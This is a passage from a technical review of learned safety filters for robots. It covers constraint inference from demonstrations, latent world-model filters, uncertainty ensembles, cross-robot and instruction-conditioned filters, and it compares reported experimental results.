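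This helps with transfer to new goals, because a safety filter has to keep the agent out of exactly these states, and they do not depend on the goal. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used an inferred constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, trained a filter on those labels, and compared it with a filter trained on the true labels.

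| System | Inferred labels: collisions, successes | True labels: collisions, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

A slower version of the training, which did not use a coarse grid of possible actions, reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%. The point robot can stop instantly, so its failure set and its unavoidable-failure set are the same. But the point robot's learned constraint also covered the region far from the obstacle, where there were no demonstrations, much as the cart's single-task constraint covered cells 4 to 9.

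### New goals but not new brakes

The rule against (8, 3) is correct for every goal as long as the cart's brakes don't change. With the stronger brake, which can take 2 off the speed, the cart can stop from (8, 3), so the rule is too cautious. With the delayed brake, the rule is too lax because it still allows (8, 2), from which the cart can no longer stop.

A planner that knows about the delay can solve the second problem by treating the learned set as the failure set and working out which states lead into it. This does not help with the stronger brake, because the learned rule does not show that (8, 3) was forbidden only because of the old brake.

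Qadri and colleagues' assumptions do not support their claim that such a planner would also be too cautious when the rule comes from a moderately agile system and the new one is less agile. They assume that the less agile system's unavoidable-failure set contains the more agile system's. A less agile system that stays within its own safe set therefore never enters the set that the old rule forbids, so the rule adds no further restriction.

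They propose learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. With demonstrations from both the original and the stronger brake, (8, 3) would no longer be forbidden. The state (9, 3) would still be forbidden, although the cart has not yet fallen there, because even the stronger brake only slows the cart to a speed of 1, which takes it to x = 10.

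They also suggest defining the constraint on features that do not depend on the dynamics. If the cart's constraint can depend only on the cell, it cannot forbid (8, 3) without forbidding all of cell 8, which experts visit at lower speeds. Engineers could then compute a new safe set for each brake. Chou and colleagues had used such a feature for a robot that slips on steep ground. They let the constraint depend only on the slope and recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration.

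### Learning from safe data alone

Some methods need recordings that may include violations, which can be dangerous to collect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations and do not need to know the dynamics. They train a model of the dynamics on the demonstrations, add random changes to the expert's actions, and simulate the results. If a changed sequence earns more reward than the expert's, the method treats it as a constraint violation. They prove that this labeling is correct if the expert is optimal and the predicted values are exact.

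In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method that also used possibly unsafe recordings scored 0.43. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier one. The tests did not include held-out goals. A new goal could lead a robot far from the demonstrations, where the dynamics model may be wrong.

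In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer constraints from video. They track points on objects with a depth camera and infer how far apart the objects must stay and how they must be oriented. In one demonstration, a person turns a hammer and inserts it into place. The planner can apply the inferred limits to new starting positions and goals. The planner was safer and more successful than the methods they compared it with.

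An agent can also imitate safe behaviour without inferring a constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses a state's similarity to the demonstrated states to estimate how likely it is to be safe. The method also discourages high values for actions in unfamiliar states, so that the agent does not pursue large rewards there. But it combines safety and task reward in one Q-function, so there is no separate constraint to reuse when the reward changes.

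## New tasks outside the critic's training data

A critic can be wrong about the states a new goal leads to, even when the safety rule it enforces is right for every goal. A neural network critic outputs an estimate for any state and action, including those unlike anything in its training data, and the estimate doesn't show how much relevant data the critic was trained on. The proof for SQRL avoids this problem by assuming that the pretraining data cover the new task (premise 4). That assumption is hard to satisfy for robots that work from camera images, since no set of recordings covers everything a camera might show. Images can also hide a change in the dynamics (premise 2), because two objects may look alike and behave differently.

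### Safety filters that learn from images

Some failures, such as an open bag of sweets spilling, are very hard to define with a formula but easy to recognise in a picture. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses labelled pictures to build a latent safety filter. The filter starts with a world model, in which an encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A failure classifier then learns which latent states count as spills. Finally, a critic and a safety policy learn from the discounted reachability recursion, with the classifier's output as the margin and the transition model in place of the real robot. The critic can learn from any number of simulated spills without causing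 real ones, but only about outcomes that the world model can predict.

The dataset for a real robot arm contained 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the arm lifting a bag of Skittles safely, and 150 of the arm spilling the candy. In use, the filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If the critic's value for that state is too low, the safety policy takes over.

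The same filter was used with a person steering the arm by remote control and with two policies trained by imitation. One policy had learned from people who lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, so its training data contained no spills. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in three of those 4 only one sweet fell out. The other policy lifted the bag carefully, and the filter did not hinder it. This is good evidence that the filter works for several task policies. But they all handled the same bag, and the recordings already included both safe and unsafe lifts.

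### A new colour and a new sweet

All the recordings showed a red bag on a wooden table. To test the filter on unfamiliar scenes, Nakamura and colleagues replayed one recorded lift that was known to cause a spill, this time with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. The filter intervened much as before, and nothing spilled.

However, the filter failed to prevent spills from bags of classic or peanut M&M's. These bags are stiffer and more papery, and the sweets differ in weight. With the classic bag, the filter did begin to override the lift before any sweets fell, but it could not prevent the spill.

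The researchers hypothesize that the two halves of the world model generalize differently, which fits the results. The encoder came from a large vision model, so it probably represents a purple bag and a red bag similarly. The transition model learned only from recordings of one kind of bag, so there is no reason to expect it to predict how a stiffer one moves. The cart's delayed brake is a similar case. The motion was the same in every trial, so the experiment tests new appearances and new dynamics but not new goals.

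### Why the useful actions are the unfamiliar ones

A new goal causes a problem even if the bag and the robot stay the same. The critic in such a filter learns from simulated runs of the safety policy, which may never touch the bag, so it has hardly any training data for scoring the grasping, dragging and lifting that a task policy proposes.

To get around this, Nakamura and colleagues score the result of the action instead of the action itself. The world model predicts the next latent state, and the critic scores what the safety policy would do from there, which is the kind of action it was trained on. The score then depends on how well the world model predicts the result of the new action. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared the two approaches on a simulated humanoid that had to put an apple into a bowl without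 its hand touching the bowl. Without a filter, the robot broke this rule on an average of 4.98 time steps per episode.

| Pretrained image encoder | Critic scores the action | Critic scores the predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| R3M | 1.88 | 8.14 |

World models built on DINO predicted the future well, so looking ahead helped. Those built on R3M predicted it badly, and looking ahead made the robot less safe than it was with no filter. Tabbara and colleagues also found that an encoder good at recognizing failures did not necessarily make a good filter.

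Predicting the results of actions is also slow and takes a lot of memory. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* describes a filter that compares thousands of candidate actions at every step. Scoring 7,600 actions directly with the critic took about 10 milliseconds, but predicting the results of 50 exhausted the computer's memory. This filter therefore needs a critic that is accurate about task-directed actions.

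### Training the critic on task data

The filter in that paper does not simply switch to the safety policy. It looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

where z is the latent state, a_safe is the safety policy's action, ε is a small allowance for errors, and α is a number below 1. (A control barrier function is a safety value that some action can always keep from falling faster than this kind of rule permits.) Take ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85. If the safest action scores 0.45, any action that scores at least 0.39 is allowed. If the safest action scores only 0.10, the limit is about 0.093, so the filter leaves less and less freedom as danger approaches.

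Comparing actions like this requires scores that vary smoothly. An ordinary failure classifier jumps from "safe" to "failed", so the critic gives almost every action the same score until the last moment. Penalizing the classifier for changing too steeply between safe and failed examples smooths the scores and needs no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, this cut the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17.

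Unfamiliar actions have a simpler remedy, which is to take half of the critic's training data from the safety policy and half from a task policy. In one test, a real arm had to lift a bag of Skittles diagonally by its closed end, which always caused a spill without a filter. With a critic trained on the mixed data, the filter removed the dangerous part of the movement and the arm slid the bag along the table. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's data, the filter let through erratic actions, and sweets spilled in 20% of trials.

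A second experiment paired the filter with an imitation-learned policy that grasped the bag safely only some of the time. It included 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Closest allowed action, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
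| Closest allowed action, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 38% to 80%, is weak evidence about coverage because the critics behind all three filters were trained on mixed data. The gain came from the smoother margin and the gentler corrections. Only the diagonal lift isolates the effect of the task data.

The remedy requires someone to supply the task policy before the critic is trained. It prepares the critic for one expected task, and a goal that nobody anticipated is as unfamiliar as before. It also makes the critic less independent of the task policy. When a training example comes from the task policy, the learning target is calculated as if the same policy also chooses the next action, so the critic is partly on-policy. A poor task policy could then make a recoverable action look dangerous, as the coin-tossing policy did for braking at (8, 2).

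### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

If designers cannot collect data for every task, the filter can try to detect situations outside its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show why this is necessary in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden region. For actions that would take the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate the region as safe.

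Missing data can cause accidents by making a critic overconfident, but it can also make a critic too cautious. In a similar simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, the training data contained no right turns, and the filter classified a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could avoid a collision.

The filter that Seo and colleagues propose, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks. Each learns from the same recordings to predict the next latent state as a probability distribution, but starts from different random values. Where there is plenty of data, the networks end up agreeing. Elsewhere they tend to differ, and the filter measures how much:

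u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If a block could fall either way and every network predicts the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is 0. The outcome is random, but the networks have learned how random it is. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, the average is much more spread out than any single prediction, and u is large.

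A step with u above a threshold ε counts as a failure, just like a toppled block. The margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ℓ is the failure classifier's output and κ a positive scaling factor. The reachability recursion does the rest. Since it works backwards from failures, the critic learns to keep away from states that lead unavoidably into the unknown, and the safety policy learns to steer back towards familiar ones.

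The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on held-out data. In a block-moving task, they held out 100 recordings. For each one, they found the value of u that 95% of its steps stayed below, then took the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the threshold. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps fall below the threshold. This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't cover how many unfamiliar steps the filter will catch, and it no longer holds if a new task produces runs of a different kind.

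The ensemble's benefit depends on what the data lack. In another driving simulation, the researchers started with 1,000 careful runs that never came too close to an obstacle and added different numbers of random runs, some of which crashed. They compared each critic's classifications with the exact safe set. The accuracy below gives safe and unsafe states equal weight, so guessing would score 0.50.

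| Random runs added | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The plain filter did no better than chance when it was trained only on careful runs. The ensemble no longer made a difference once the training data included 500 random runs.

### One filter, two task policies

The block-moving task also directly tests a filter with an unfamiliar policy. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The filters learned from 3,000 runs of a policy trained with Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method. Seo and colleagues then used them to guard both that policy and a diffusion policy, which had learned by imitating 200 safe runs.

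| Task policy | Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | none | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Dreamer | plain latent filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Dreamer | UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Diffusion | none | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Diffusion | plain latent filter | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion | UNISafe | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The plain filter reduced failures from 0.41 to 0.30 with the policy that had supplied its data, but increased them from 0.44 to 0.51 with the diffusion policy. Both policies had the same goal, so changing the policy was enough to make the filter harmful.

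The world model's prediction error suggests the cause. Without a filter, the error averaged 59 on the Dreamer policy's runs and 90 on the diffusion policy's, so the diffusion policy led the robot into situations that the model predicted less well. A filter that only missed dangers would leave the failure rate unchanged. To raise it, the filter must also replace harmless actions with harmful ones. The plain filter overrode about 9% of steps, and its safety policy always picks the action with the highest safety score. Where the scores are unreliable, that action is likely to be one the critic overrates.

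UNISafe cut the diffusion policy's failures by about two thirds, or 29 percentage points, but successes rose by only 5 points, while unfinished runs rose by 24. A filter should behave this way when it has little information about what the policy is attempting, but the result means that transfer to a new policy preserved safety much better than usefulness.

The researchers repeated the test with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. With the Dreamer policy, the failure rate fell from 0.52 to 0.22 with UNISafe but only to 0.49 with the plain filter. With the diffusion policy, the plain filter again increased the failure rate, from 0.58 to 0.62, while UNISafe reduced it to 0.31. The world model's error on the Dreamer policy's unfiltered runs was lower with these blocks than with the ordinary ones. The new blocks may therefore not have been unfamiliar to the model, and the results may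 not show how well the filters handle changed dynamics.

### New robot bodies

Changing a robot's body alters its dynamics in a way that the designer can describe to the critic, and *CrossSafe* uses such a description. Its filter treats a robot arm as a chain of links and receives each link's position, orientation, speed and place in the chain, calculated from the robot's technical description. The same network processes every link, so a seventh joint just adds an item to the input. The critic scores each link separately, and the lowest scores largely determine the overall assessment.

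The tests used five two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. In each scene, a drinks carton stood in the robot's way, and the motion planner did not account for it. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this and three other robots | Filter trained on the other four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
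| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

On average, filters kept a little over half of their benefit on a robot they had never controlled, but results varied considerably between robots. On the Piper, a filter that had not trained on it caused more collisions than it prevented, while two other robots did better with a filter that had not trained on them than with one that had. Each figure in the last column comes from a single trained filter, so some of this variation may be due to chance in training. Filters trained on only one robot did worse on the other four, with an average collision rate of 54.4%.

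The low figure for the Aloha robot is less impressive than it looks because the robot avoided the carton mainly by not completing its tasks. Averaged over the five tasks, its success rate fell from 24% without a filter to about 2% with the filter trained on that robot.

*CrossSafe* shows that one filter can work for several tasks and, less reliably, for a new robot body. It trained every filter on all five tasks, so it does not show whether a filter would protect a robot doing a sixth.

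The critic in *CrossSafe* receives the new arm's lengths and joints as inputs, whereas the latent filter received no input indicating that the M&M's bag was stiffer. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* similarly gives its filter a description of the failure set in words. A designer who expects the cart's brakes to vary could give the critic the braking strength as an input and train it on several values. This only works for changes that somebody foresaw and can measure.

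### What each remedy can detect

Suppose the cart's critic has trained only on runs to cell 4, and a user now asks the cart to go to cell 9. In a separate case, the brake starts to respond one step late on a familiar stretch of track. The available warning signs react differently to these two changes.

| Warning sign | Unfamiliar cells | Delayed brake on familiar track |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | high before the cart gets there | none |
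| Lower safety scores for actions missing from the data | present before the cart gets there | none, since the data include plenty of braking |
| Difference between prediction and outcome | only once the cart is there | appears the first time the cart brakes |

An ensemble compares its members' predictions only with one another, so it cannot detect an error they all share. If every member learned from data collected with the old brake, they all wrongly predict that braking at (2, 2) leads to (3, 1). Disagreement can therefore help with premise 4, but premise 2 can fail without causing any disagreement. Agreement does not prove accuracy even in familiar situations because, as Seo and colleagues point out, the world model can be biased there too.

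Pessimism, the second sign in the table, lowers the scores of rare actions without measuring how uncertain they are. Seo and colleagues tried two standard versions in the block task. One reduced the Dreamer policy's failure rate from 0.41 to 0.33. The other overrode 55% of steps and left the failure rate at 0.41. They attribute these results to the penalty shifting safety values by different amounts in different places. A value of 0 is supposed to mark the edge of the safe set, but after these shifts no single threshold does.

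The kind of uncertainty the filter measures also matters. A version of UNISafe that did not separate randomness from lack of knowledge had slightly fewer failures than the standard version (0.18 against 0.20), but it left 28% of runs unfinished instead of 8% because ordinary noise also made it stop.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the third sign. Its filter compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one computed from the next image. It uses recent errors to calculate a range of possible true latent states, then acts on the lowest safety value in that range. The range grows when predictions go wrong and shrinks when they improve. In the cart example, using the faulty brake at (2, 2) would lead to (4, 2) instead of (3, 1), and the filter would become more cautious with five cells of track still ahead. If the cart first used the faulty brake at (8, 2), the filter would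 detect the error only as the cart fell.

Calibration sets the threshold that turns one of these signals into a decision, and a poor threshold can lead to wrong decisions even when the signal is good. When Seo and colleagues raised their threshold by 0.3 in a driving test, the critic's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.71.

When UNISafe detects a problem, it hands control to the safety policy, but the situation may be unfamiliar to that policy too. If the safety policy's action also gives too much disagreement, the robot halts and waits for help. In a real game of Jenga, the robot carried on when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, and halted when the scene looked very different from its training data. Halting is sensible for a robot arm playing Jenga, but a drone in flight doesn't have that option, which brings us back to premise 5.

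*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what its encoder preserves. If a full bag and a half-empty one produce the same latent state, the critic must give them the same score, and an ensemble using that state cannot tell them apart either. One of the designs compared in the paper adds a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. This training encourages the encoder to keep details that distinguished safe from unsafe situations in the recorded tasks, but a new task may depend on a detail that made no difference in any of them.

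## Safety rules that depend on the instruction

Suppose a robot arm works at a table with a mug and a plate on it. The arm has to touch the mug if the instruction is to pick it up, but touching the mug is a collision if the instruction is to pick up the plate. A filter that counts touching the mug as a failure never lets the arm pick it up, while one that doesn't will let the arm knock the mug over on its way to the plate. Premise 1, that failure means the same under every goal, is therefore false for much of what people want robots to do. It held in most of the earlier experiments because falling over or hitting a wall is a failure whatever the goal.

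The rule "touch only what you were told to pick up" is the same for both instructions, though, and only the resulting set of forbidden states changes. Several recent methods therefore give the critic a description of the constraint as an extra input, so one network can handle many sets of forbidden states.

### What the extra input changes

If c stands for the constraint and h(s, c) for the margin under that constraint, the reachability recursion becomes

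V(s, c) = min{h(s, c), max over a of V(f(s, a), c)}

The constraint stays the same from one step to the next, so this is a separate problem for each c, and one critic has to learn all the solutions. For the cart, c can be the last cell of the track, L:

V(x, v, L) = L − x − v(v−1)/2

At (8, 2), this gives 0 if L = 9 and −1 if L = 8, so the same filter allows the cart into that state on the longer track but not on the shorter one.

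The formula is correct for every L, but a learned critic is trained on only a sample of constraints. The extra input therefore restores premise 1 but makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, because the training data must now cover constraints as well as states and actions. A critic trained on tracks that end between cells 7 and 12 will probably work for L = 10 even if that value was missing from the data. It is much less likely to work for L = 30. No value of L can express a speed limit on cells 4 to 6.

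The constraint may also change during a run. If the cart is at (8, 2) on the longer track and the user moves the limit to cell 8, the cart will break the new rule even though it obeyed the filter at every step. A separate guarantee for each constraint is not enough, because the state must also be in the new safe set when the constraint switches. Such switches are common. When the arm has to put the mug on the plate, the plate changes from an obstacle to the destination as soon as the hand holds the mug. This causes little trouble for an arm that can stop almost at once, but it might be a problem for a drone.

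### A picture of what to avoid

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image. A robot sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. In one job it must keep them out of a region, and in the next it may have to collect them there and keep them out of a different region. The user sets the constraint by giving the filter a photograph of objects where they should not be.

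The method builds on the latent safety filters from the previous section. A small extra network projects the latent states of the current scene and the user's picture into a space where their similarity reflects how close together the objects are. A state counts as a failure if this similarity reaches a threshold. The critic is trained in the world model's simulations, with randomly chosen images from the recordings as constraints.

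The researchers tested this on a simulated car with 50 constraint images and compared the critic's classifications with the exact safe sets. The critic's accuracy was 0.94, with safe and unsafe states weighted equally. A filter trained for a single constraint scored 0.97 on that constraint, so handling many constraints reduced accuracy only slightly. Without the extra network, accuracy fell to 0.76. It was 0.85 when the critic trained on only nine typical images and replaced the user's picture with the nearest of them, which shows how much accuracy depends on varied training constraints.

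The extra network discards information that the critic needs. When the critic received only projected states, its safety policy avoided failure from 50% of safe starting points instead of 92%. The projection keeps the car's position, which determines whether the car has failed, but not its heading, which determines whether it can still turn away.

On the real arm, Agrawal and colleagues compared their filter with three ordinary ones, each trained for a different region of the table. When they asked for protection of a region between two of these, only their filter detected the danger. But this region was new to the ordinary filters and not to theirs. They assume that the user's picture resembles images from the world model's training, so their experiments include no strictly held-out constraints.

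### A rule in words

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests whether a safety filter avoids an object named in an instruction if it has never had to avoid that object before. Its critic receives two camera views, the robot's joint readings and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The vision-language part of π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, encodes these inputs together. The filter was trained with only three obstacles: a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book.

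Even with these familiar obstacles, the filter was unreliable. When the robot had to carry a block to a goal area, it hit a forbidden object in 76% of runs without the filter and 46% with it, and the filter lowered its success rate from 100% to 40%. A version that received exact object positions from the simulator also collided in 46% of runs, so poor vision was probably not the main cause of the collisions. When the robot had to wipe a table, the filter reduced the collision rate from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt the robot removed fell from 62% to 6%.

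The researchers tested whether the filter responds to the words by putting two objects in each scene and naming only one as an obstacle. They then steered the robot towards each object in turn. The held-out objects were a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box.

| Task and objects | Robot touched the named obstacle | Robot touched the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying, training objects | 26% | 74% |
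| Carrying, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, training objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

A perfect filter would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. In the carrying task, naming an object lowered the contact rate by 48 percentage points when the objects were familiar, but by only 8 when they were new. Most of what the filter had learned about obeying the sentence therefore applied only to the three training objects. In the wiping task, the effect shrank less, from 18 points to 14, but it was already smaller with familiar objects.

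The results look better in a block-stacking task, where the sentence names the block the robot should grasp next. An unfiltered controller always reaches for the nearest block, which is never the right one at the start. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot only ever grasped the block named at that moment, and the share in which it completed the stack.

| Blocks | Grasped in the right order | Completed the stack |
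|---|---|---|
| Three, training colours | 80% | 52% |
| Three, two in new colours | 82% | 42% |
| Three, two in new colours and a new shape | 72% | 28% |
| The same, but the sentence calls a cylinder a "cube" | 64% | 22% |
| Three, with a cube and a cylinder of one colour | 62% | 32% |
| Four, training colours | 64% | 0% |
| Four, two in new colours | 44% | 0% |

With three blocks, new colours alone did not affect how often the order was right, but when cylinders also replaced two of the cubes, that rate fell from 82% to 72% of runs. The filter evidently uses both colour and shape, since it did worse when either was misleading or uninformative. The encoder's pretraining data probably included yellow and purple objects, which would explain why new colours were easy.

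These figures are weaker evidence about safety than they appear to be. The failure function in this task is negative whenever the gripper is more than a set distance from the named block, so avoiding failure means going to that block, and the filter is in effect carrying out the task instruction. The experiment shows that a critic can follow a description of a new target, but the moka pot is a better test of whether it can avoid a new danger.

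Training the critic also requires labeling which states break a rule expressed in words. These labels were calculated from distances in the simulator, which works for "avoid the milk box" but not for "don't spill anything". Of eleven vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) tested as judges, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall. It recognized 95% of harmless states but only 56% of failures, so a critic trained on its labels would learn that many failures are safe.

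### Obstacle positions, with errors on the cautious side

If a constraint consists only of obstacles with known positions and sizes, the designer can give the critic those numbers directly. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, do this for a robot moving among circular obstacles. They also try to make any remaining errors fall on the cautious side.

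Their method learns a function W that should satisfy two conditions. In the discrete notation used for the cart, these are:

- W(s, c) ≤ h(s, c) in every state.
- From every state where W(s, c) ≥ 0, some action leads to a state where W is at least as high.

A robot that starts where W is at least 0 can keep taking such actions, so W never falls below 0. The margin h is at least as large as W, so the robot never enters the failure set. Every state that W marks as safe is therefore safe. The true value V meets both conditions, but so does a function that equals −100 everywhere, so training also makes W as large as the conditions allow. (Jang and Xiao work in continuous time and look a fixed time ahead, which turns the condition on actions into an inequality about how fast W changes.)

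The network satisfies the condition on h almost automatically, because it outputs a smoothed version of h minus a non-negative amount. Training only penalizes breaches of the other condition, so the filter has no formal guarantee. This still improves on fitting the reachability equation directly. Jang and Xiao prove that a function that fits their equation almost everywhere, but not at every point, either equals the true value or overestimates it, and overestimating is the dangerous error.

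The method also limits how many constraints the training has to cover. A robot with top speed v can travel at most vT in time T, so obstacles well beyond that distance cannot affect its safety in that time. The critic receives only nearby obstacles, at most six, with their positions relative to the robot. If there are more, the method merges pairs into larger circles that cover both. Six circles can be described by a short list of bounded numbers, so the training program can search for arrangements where W breaks its condition and train on those, which would be impossible for the set of all possible sentences.

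The training scenes were small, but the tests with a simulated car included larger obstacles, dead ends, and a scene with 36 obstacles and 6.5 times the area. In the nine settings where six circles were enough, the car never collided, and W marked between 96.7% and 99.9% of the true safe set as safe. Each of six comparison methods either collided or marked unsafe states as safe in at least one setting. The new method failed only in more crowded settings, where it had to merge circles.

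Jang and Xiao also tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. In scenes with densely packed spheres, 59% of the inputs contained merged spheres larger than any in training. The quadrotor collided in 0.16% of runs in these scenes, compared with 0.60% for an earlier method that also takes the obstacles as input. But the filter recognized only 79% of the states known to be safe, compared with 99% for the earlier method. Unfamiliar constraints therefore mainly made this filter more restrictive, whereas new objects doubled the language-conditioned filter's collision rate in the carrying task.

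Constraints that apply together need a critic that takes them all as input, because training a separate critic for each obstacle and using the lowest of their values can overestimate safety. For example, a car approaching two side-by-side obstacles may be able to avoid the left one by swerving right and the right one by swerving left, but unable to avoid both. Each critic's value then indicates that the car is safe. Jang and Xiao tested the lowest-value method with exact values for each individual obstacle, and the car still collided in 1.3% of runs among dead ends.

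### Filters for robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because one such policy can attempt many tasks, its filter needs to determine what counts as an obstacle each time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a filter called AEGIS that does this without training a critic:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image and names the object most likely to get in the robot's way.
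2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its position and shape.
3. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the object and puts another around the robot's gripper.
4. At every step, it looks for the movement u closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −10h, where h is the distance between the ellipsoids.

With this rule, the gripper may approach the obstacle at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 centimetres away, but only 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the program has chosen the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent.

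The same paper also introduces a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 simulated household tasks. The tasks form four groups, one of which consists of longer, multi-step tasks. On Level I the obstacle stands near the target object, and on Level II it stands in the robot's path. Each task has 50 runs at each level.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, identify the target using the policy's attention heads, components that give different weights to different parts of the input. They found that one head in the policy π0.5 consistently gives the most weight to the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter measures this weight at every step, adds it up for each object over recent images and divides the total by the object's visible area, so that large objects have no advantage. It treats the object with the highest score as the target and everything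 else as an obstacle. If the two highest scores are too close, it treats every object as an obstacle.

Both teams tested π0.5 on SafeLIBERO with stationary obstacles and the full range of gripper movements. Park and colleagues used a stand-in for AEGIS that takes the true obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The table shows averages over all four task groups and both levels.

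| Experiment | Filter | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | none | 83% | 58% |
| Hu and colleagues | AEGIS | 31% | 68% |
| Park and colleagues | none | 82% | 56% |
| Park and colleagues | true obstacle, fixed at the start | 21% | 70% |
| Park and colleagues | target from attention | 27% | 69% |

The unfiltered results agree closely, so it is reasonable to compare the two experiments. AEGIS and the attention-guided filter performed about equally well, and because they also track objects differently, the gap is too small to rank them. Both filters helped the robot complete more tasks, because an obstacle it knocks over can hide the target or block the way.

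Reading the target at every step helps when obstacles move. On a new level with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, and 27% with the attention-guided filter. AEGIS would probably have the same problem with moving obstacles, since it also locates its obstacle only once. Calling a vision-language model at every step would take too long.

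### The effect on the policy

These filters need no retraining when the policy changes, but their effect on performance depends on the policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) ran AEGIS with a different model, OpenVLA-OFT, which the researchers had already trained on collision-free demonstrations. The filter lowered the share of runs that succeeded without a collision from 39.0% to 28.5% on Level I and from 43.4% to 30.5% on Level II.

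This may be because, as Hu and colleagues observed, their filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy then behaved erratically. A filter helps less when the policy already avoids most obstacles, but these disruptions can do just as much harm. The optimality theorem for perfect filters does not rule this out, because it guarantees good performance only for a policy that has learned with the filter in place.

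One remedy is to correct the movement while the policy is still generating it. The policy π0.5 starts with ten random actions and refines them in ten rounds. After each round, *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) predicts where the gripper would go and makes the smallest change that avoids a collision. In later rounds, the policy can adapt the remaining actions to that change.

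English and colleagues compared their results with those of AEGIS when the filter could change the gripper's position but not its orientation. The share of collision-free runs rose from 77.9% to 82.8%, and the success rate from 68.1% to 81.6%. On the long tasks, success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%, as one would expect if repeated late corrections disrupt the policy. But the new method received exact obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find the obstacles itself. The time limits also seem to have differed. Hu and colleagues stopped runs in three of the task groups after 300 steps, while English and colleagues report average run lengths above 300 for several tasks in those groups. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from correcting earlier.

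### Rules that geometry cannot express

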